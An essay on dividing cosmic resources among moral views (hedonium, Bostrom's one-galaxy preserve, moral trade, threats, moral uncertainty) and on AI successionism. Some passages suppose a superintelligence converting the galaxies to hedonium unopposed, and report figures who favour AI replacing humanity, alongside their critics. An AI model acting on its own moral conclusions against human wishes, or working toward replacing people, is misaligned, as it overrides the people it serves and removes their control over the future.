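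Yudkowsky and Soares expect things like joy to exist in the distant future mainly if some powerful agent wants them to. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could work just as efficiently without consciousness, as the chess computer Deep Blue did without pleasure or pain. An AI that started out conscious might remove its own consciousness if it didn't value it and had no use for it. Deep Blue is weak evidence that a superintelligence could do without consciousness, because it could only play chess. A mind that has to handle every kind of problem might need something like the global workspace that some theories identify with consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't understand the question well enough to be confident.

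If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and about happy experiences lower still. But they wouldn't be shocked if it did. They think training systems like today's large language models might happen to produce something like happiness and a desire for more of it. They also imagine a future OpenAI model, GPT-7, accidentally building a GPT-8 that values consciousness and happiness.

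Even then, they think the result could be a disaster. If the AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel maximum pleasure, they would consider it "an incomprehensible tragedy" compared with a future of people who care about one another and live full lives. A hedonist would prefer the future filled with these brains.

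## Dividing cosmic resources when moral views disagree

Hedonists and people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's horror at hedonium might both get most of what they want, because the universe is very large. Bostrom's preserve is meant to make this possible by keeping one galaxy for humans, animals and whatever they develop into, while the rest becomes hedonium. He says he would be inclined to prefer this to converting everything.

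### One galaxy in a hundred billion

Bostrom's plan preserves one galaxy and leaves about a hundred billion for hedonium. On a linear view, doubling the resources that are used well doubles the value, so a linear hedonist who accepts the plan gives up about one part in 10¹¹ of what she could have had. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies we could ever affect at 20 billion. With that figure, she gives up the equivalent of one cent out of $200 million.

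On a bounded view, the value that resources can produce has a limit, so people who hold such a view may want little more than the preserve. Suppose *x* galaxies give them *x*/(*x* + 0.001) of that limit. One galaxy then provides 99.9 percent of it, and all the others together would add at most 0.1 percent.

Häggström objects that creating hedonium elsewhere doesn't justify keeping the Milky Way as a preserve. He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and choosing whether to preserve the Milky Way or convert it to hedonium too. The choice changes nothing outside the Milky Way, but inside it, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström suggests that dismissing this loss as fractionally small may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but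 doubts that it is consistent with giving great weight to morality if hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

He is right about a hedonist who can convert everything unopposed, since her view gives her no reason to spare the Milky Way. But other people may oppose her, and if refusing them a preserve gave them even a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping her completely, she would be accepting an expected loss of a hundred galaxies to gain one. So she has reason to grant the preserve to avoid conflict, but only while others might be able to stop her. The superintelligence in Häggström's argument, which discovers that hedonism is true and acts on it, might face no such opposition.

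### Happiness machines

The preserve works because one side wants nearly everything and the other wants one galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a disagreement that a preserve wouldn't settle. Suppose a future civilization fills space with "happiness machines," blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future could lack almost everything of value. If the civilization instead fills space with people who have friends, make discoveries and appreciate beauty, a hedonist could see an enormous waste of resources that might have supported happiness machines.

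If both views are linear in resources, each side loses value in proportion to the galaxies it gives up. An even split gives each side half the value it would get from having all the resources, and an even split among ten such views gives each a tenth.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 1. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between those two. They call a moral view easygoing if many of the futures we might get without deliberately aiming for the best would be mostly great, and fussy if hardly any would, say fewer than 1 percent.

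Linear views are fussy because they require a civilization to use most of the galaxies, and to do so in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of matter probably produce far more value than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's rankings of their own memories are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But if the gap between designs is anything like the thousandfold gap between the flat pulse and the endless music in the earlier example, a hedonist who gets every galaxy but the wrong design loses nearly all the possible value.

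Two hedonists could disagree as badly as a hedonist and an objective-list theorist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, points out that two people who became classical utilitarians might still disagree about which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best. If one wanted simple, uniform pleasure and the other wanted rich, complex experiences, each would regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted.

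Bounded views can be fussy too if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. Distant aliens may already account for so much of that value that humanity can add only a tiny amount. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so the view is linear in practice. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

Suppose the view limits the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, then adds the two. Once a civilization has approached the limit for good things, more of them hardly help, but a small quantity of something bad still does serious damage. Forethought calculates that using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things, roughly one star system's worth, could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great. People with this view couldn't ignore what happened outside their preserve, because a trace of dolorium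 in a distant galaxy could cancel much of the value of everything good.

A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is more easygoing, but it has a strange implication. If a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones, the future is worth no more than extinction, yet adding one happy society around a single star could make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing. That may be true of moral theories, but people do the bargaining, and they can accept an offer without a consistent formula. Many would be delighted with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a common-sense utopia, a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system.

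### Trades, threats and bans

*Convergence and Compromise* compares moral trade to a multimillionaire's attempt to collect every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because most collectors would rather have his money. Similarly, a small group of total utilitarians might end up with nearly all the distant galaxies if everyone else cared mainly about the Milky Way. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals and draw up contracts that nobody could break.

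Two linear views can gain from trade by finding what Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose one side wants bliss, the other wants wisdom, and some possible mind is 80 percent as good as the best design by each side's standard. Filling every galaxy with such minds gives both sides 80 percent of what they want, compared with 50 percent from an even split. But if even the best hybrid is only a thousandth as good as each side's preferred design, it gives each side 0.1 percent, and they would do better to split the galaxies. Forethought expects the real situation to be closer to this second case.

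People with similar moral views may have less to trade than people with very different ones. If two people care most about worship but worship different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both, and either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

Factions could also make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to wish that Alice had never been involved. A hedonist would be vulnerable to the same tactic from anyone who could make dolorium. Forethought warns that carrying out threats with even a small fraction of resources could destroy most of the future's value if bad things outweigh good ones. It also isn't confident that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such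 a system would last.

A majority might outlaw what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to most rich countries criminalizing MDMA and psychedelic drugs, although a hedonist could argue that these are the best goods money can buy. Hedonium would be an obvious candidate for a ban, because few people in Inglis's survey wanted a future of pure pleasure.

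### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Someone deciding how to use the galaxies may also be unsure which moral view is right. Suppose she gives linear hedonism a 40 percent chance of being true, a linear objective-list view 35 percent, and a bounded view under which one galaxy of rich lives would be enough the remaining 25 percent. The table shows what fraction of each view's best outcome each of four plans would achieve. The probabilities are invented, and the scores are rounded.

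| Plan | Linear hedonism (40%) | Linear objective-list view (35%) | Bounded view (25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Rich lives everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rich lives in the Milky Way, and elsewhere 53% hedonium and 47% rich lives | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.63 |

If she acts on the view she finds most likely, she chooses the first plan and gives up the Milky Way for a gain of one part in 10¹¹, even though she thinks hedonism is probably false. Her choice also depends on how she counts views. If she splits hedonism into two views, one about pulses and one about symphonies, and gives each 20 percent credence, the objective-list view becomes the most likely, although she is just as confident as before that only pleasure matters.

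If she maximizes expected value, she chooses the second plan, which is Bostrom's. But the table gives equal weight to the best outcome on each view. If the best outcome on the objective-list view counted twice as much, rich lives everywhere would score 0.95 and easily win. Neither view determines the exchange rate between them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the seemingly neutral rule of setting every view's best outcome to 1 has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The best outcome on a linear view became over a billion times better, so rescaling it to 1 would make smaller outcomes count for less than a billionth of what they had before. A linear view would then have almost no influence on a decision about Earth, just because the universe had turned out to be larger.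 The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible give linear views more influence when all the options are better than extinction. This creates the opposite danger, that a view the decision-maker considers unlikely determines the whole decision because so much is at stake if it is true.

She could instead imagine a delegate for each view and let the delegates bargain. A standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, maximizes the product of what the parties gain compared with having no deal. Here each gain is raised to the power of that view's probability. If *h* is the share of the distant galaxies that becomes hedonium, and every view gets nothing without a deal, she should maximize

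*h*^0.4 × (1 − *h*)^0.35

The bounded view gets its galaxy whatever *h* is, so it does not affect which value of *h* is best. The product is greatest when *h* is 0.4/0.75, or about 53 percent, which gives the fourth plan.

Each view gets something from this plan, but the split depends on what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose a real faction of objective-list theorists could credibly threaten to make enough dolorium to leave the hedonists at −0.5. The hedonists' gain from a deal is then *h* + 0.5, and the best *h* falls to 30 percent. They lose almost half of their galaxies because of the threat, even though no one makes any dolorium. A person weighing views on her own can forbid her imaginary delegates to make threats. Real factions would need someone to enforce that rule, and their shares would depend on how much power they had, not on how likely their views were to be true.

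### Successionists and their critics

The current public argument is mostly about who should inherit the Earth, not about distant galaxies. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor," an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness. If AI could carry the flame much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value we could never imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

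Vox calls people with such views AI successionists. It reports that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." Richard Sutton, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, told Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that our consciousness "can go on without meat humans." Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied in the same article that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime.

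Most of these people aren't asking for hedonium. Faggella mentions bliss alongside other kinds of value, and Verdon mainly wants more intelligence. Some of the people at the symposium hoped to merge with machines rather than disappear. A galaxy of identical pulses of pleasure might disappoint them as much as it would their critics. Successionists with cosmic ambitions also have the same reason as a linear hedonist to leave the Earth alone, since they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

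The critics have different objections. Sigal Samuel's Vox article argues that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us." A hedonist can accept the first part and reply that the pleasure in hedonium is valuable to the minds that feel it. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the comparison between creating AI successors and our evolution from apes. It compares AI successors to llamas that chimps raise for meat. The llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Its author would rather have human descendants spread through space, even if they spread more slowly and produced fewer "utils." This is a preference for particular successors, much like G. A. Cohen's preference for his own college, and a larger total of utils doesn't refute it.

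*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's appeal psychologically. People who build AI want to be heroes and to believe that the future will be good, but they also know that their work may be dangerous. Welcoming AI as a successor relieves this tension. This may explain why some developers hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has taken the other side, writing that the company wants to build tools that help people and "not entities to replace them." The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* casts doubt on this, citing his 2017 statement that humans would either merge with machines or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence." Joe Carlsmith, who estimated how much computation a brain does, takes a middle position on the podcast The Trajectory. He thinks of a worthy successor as a wiser civilization,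 and of AI as tools for thinking more clearly about what is good.

### Waiting before dividing the galaxies

If we expect to become wiser, we have a reason not to do anything irreversible yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first wave of space settlement will capture essentially all the resources we will ever have, and that AI-driven industrial growth could bring it within years or decades. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few people could end up owning nearly everything. If everyone got an equal share but had little chance to trade, many galaxies would belong to people who had no use for them.

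Hedonium would be hard to undo even if engineers could reuse the matter, because dismantling it would end the minds inside. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers minds that would benefit so much from resources that they would have a stronger claim to them than any human. Failing to respect these claims could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. The people in the preserve might have created minds with a better claim to the Milky Way than their own.

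Bostrom estimates that waiting wastes relatively little starlight. The greater danger is that something could go wrong in the meantime. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future is 10 percent as good as it could be, for an expected value of 8 percent. Suppose waiting lowers the chance of survival to 75 percent. If what people learn makes the future 15 percent as good as it could be, the expected value rises to about 11 percent. If they learn only enough to reach 10.5 percent, it falls slightly, and starting sooner would have been better.

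A delay also has to bind everyone, because a single faction that launches its probes early could take what the others are saving. Preventing that might require an authority powerful enough to impose its own moral view on how the galaxies are used. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worries that if rival powers still exist when space settlement begins, they could fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. He would like the United States and China to agree in advance to build one superintelligence together, since neither knows which would win. The linked paper describes a benefit of keeping two systems, which could learn from each other, compete and trade.

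More time for reflection might not produce agreement. *Convergence and Compromise* compares people today to walkers who have each gone ten meters from the same spot. They are still close together, whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Similarly, people who now agree that health and freedom are good might eventually hold linear views that have nothing in common.

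Wealth could have a similar effect. At present, most people want things that a small part of one galaxy could supply, so a linear hedonist could get their consent to use the rest by offering them very little. Once people have those things, they may want more copies of themselves, or more galaxies just to own, and each additional galaxy might matter to them as much as the last. Factions therefore have a reason to agree early on a preserve and a ban on threats, and to decide later what to do with the other galaxies. But an early agreement would leave out minds that don't exist yet and moral views that nobody has thought of. Allowing later generations to revise the agreement to include them would also allow those generations to abolish the preserve.
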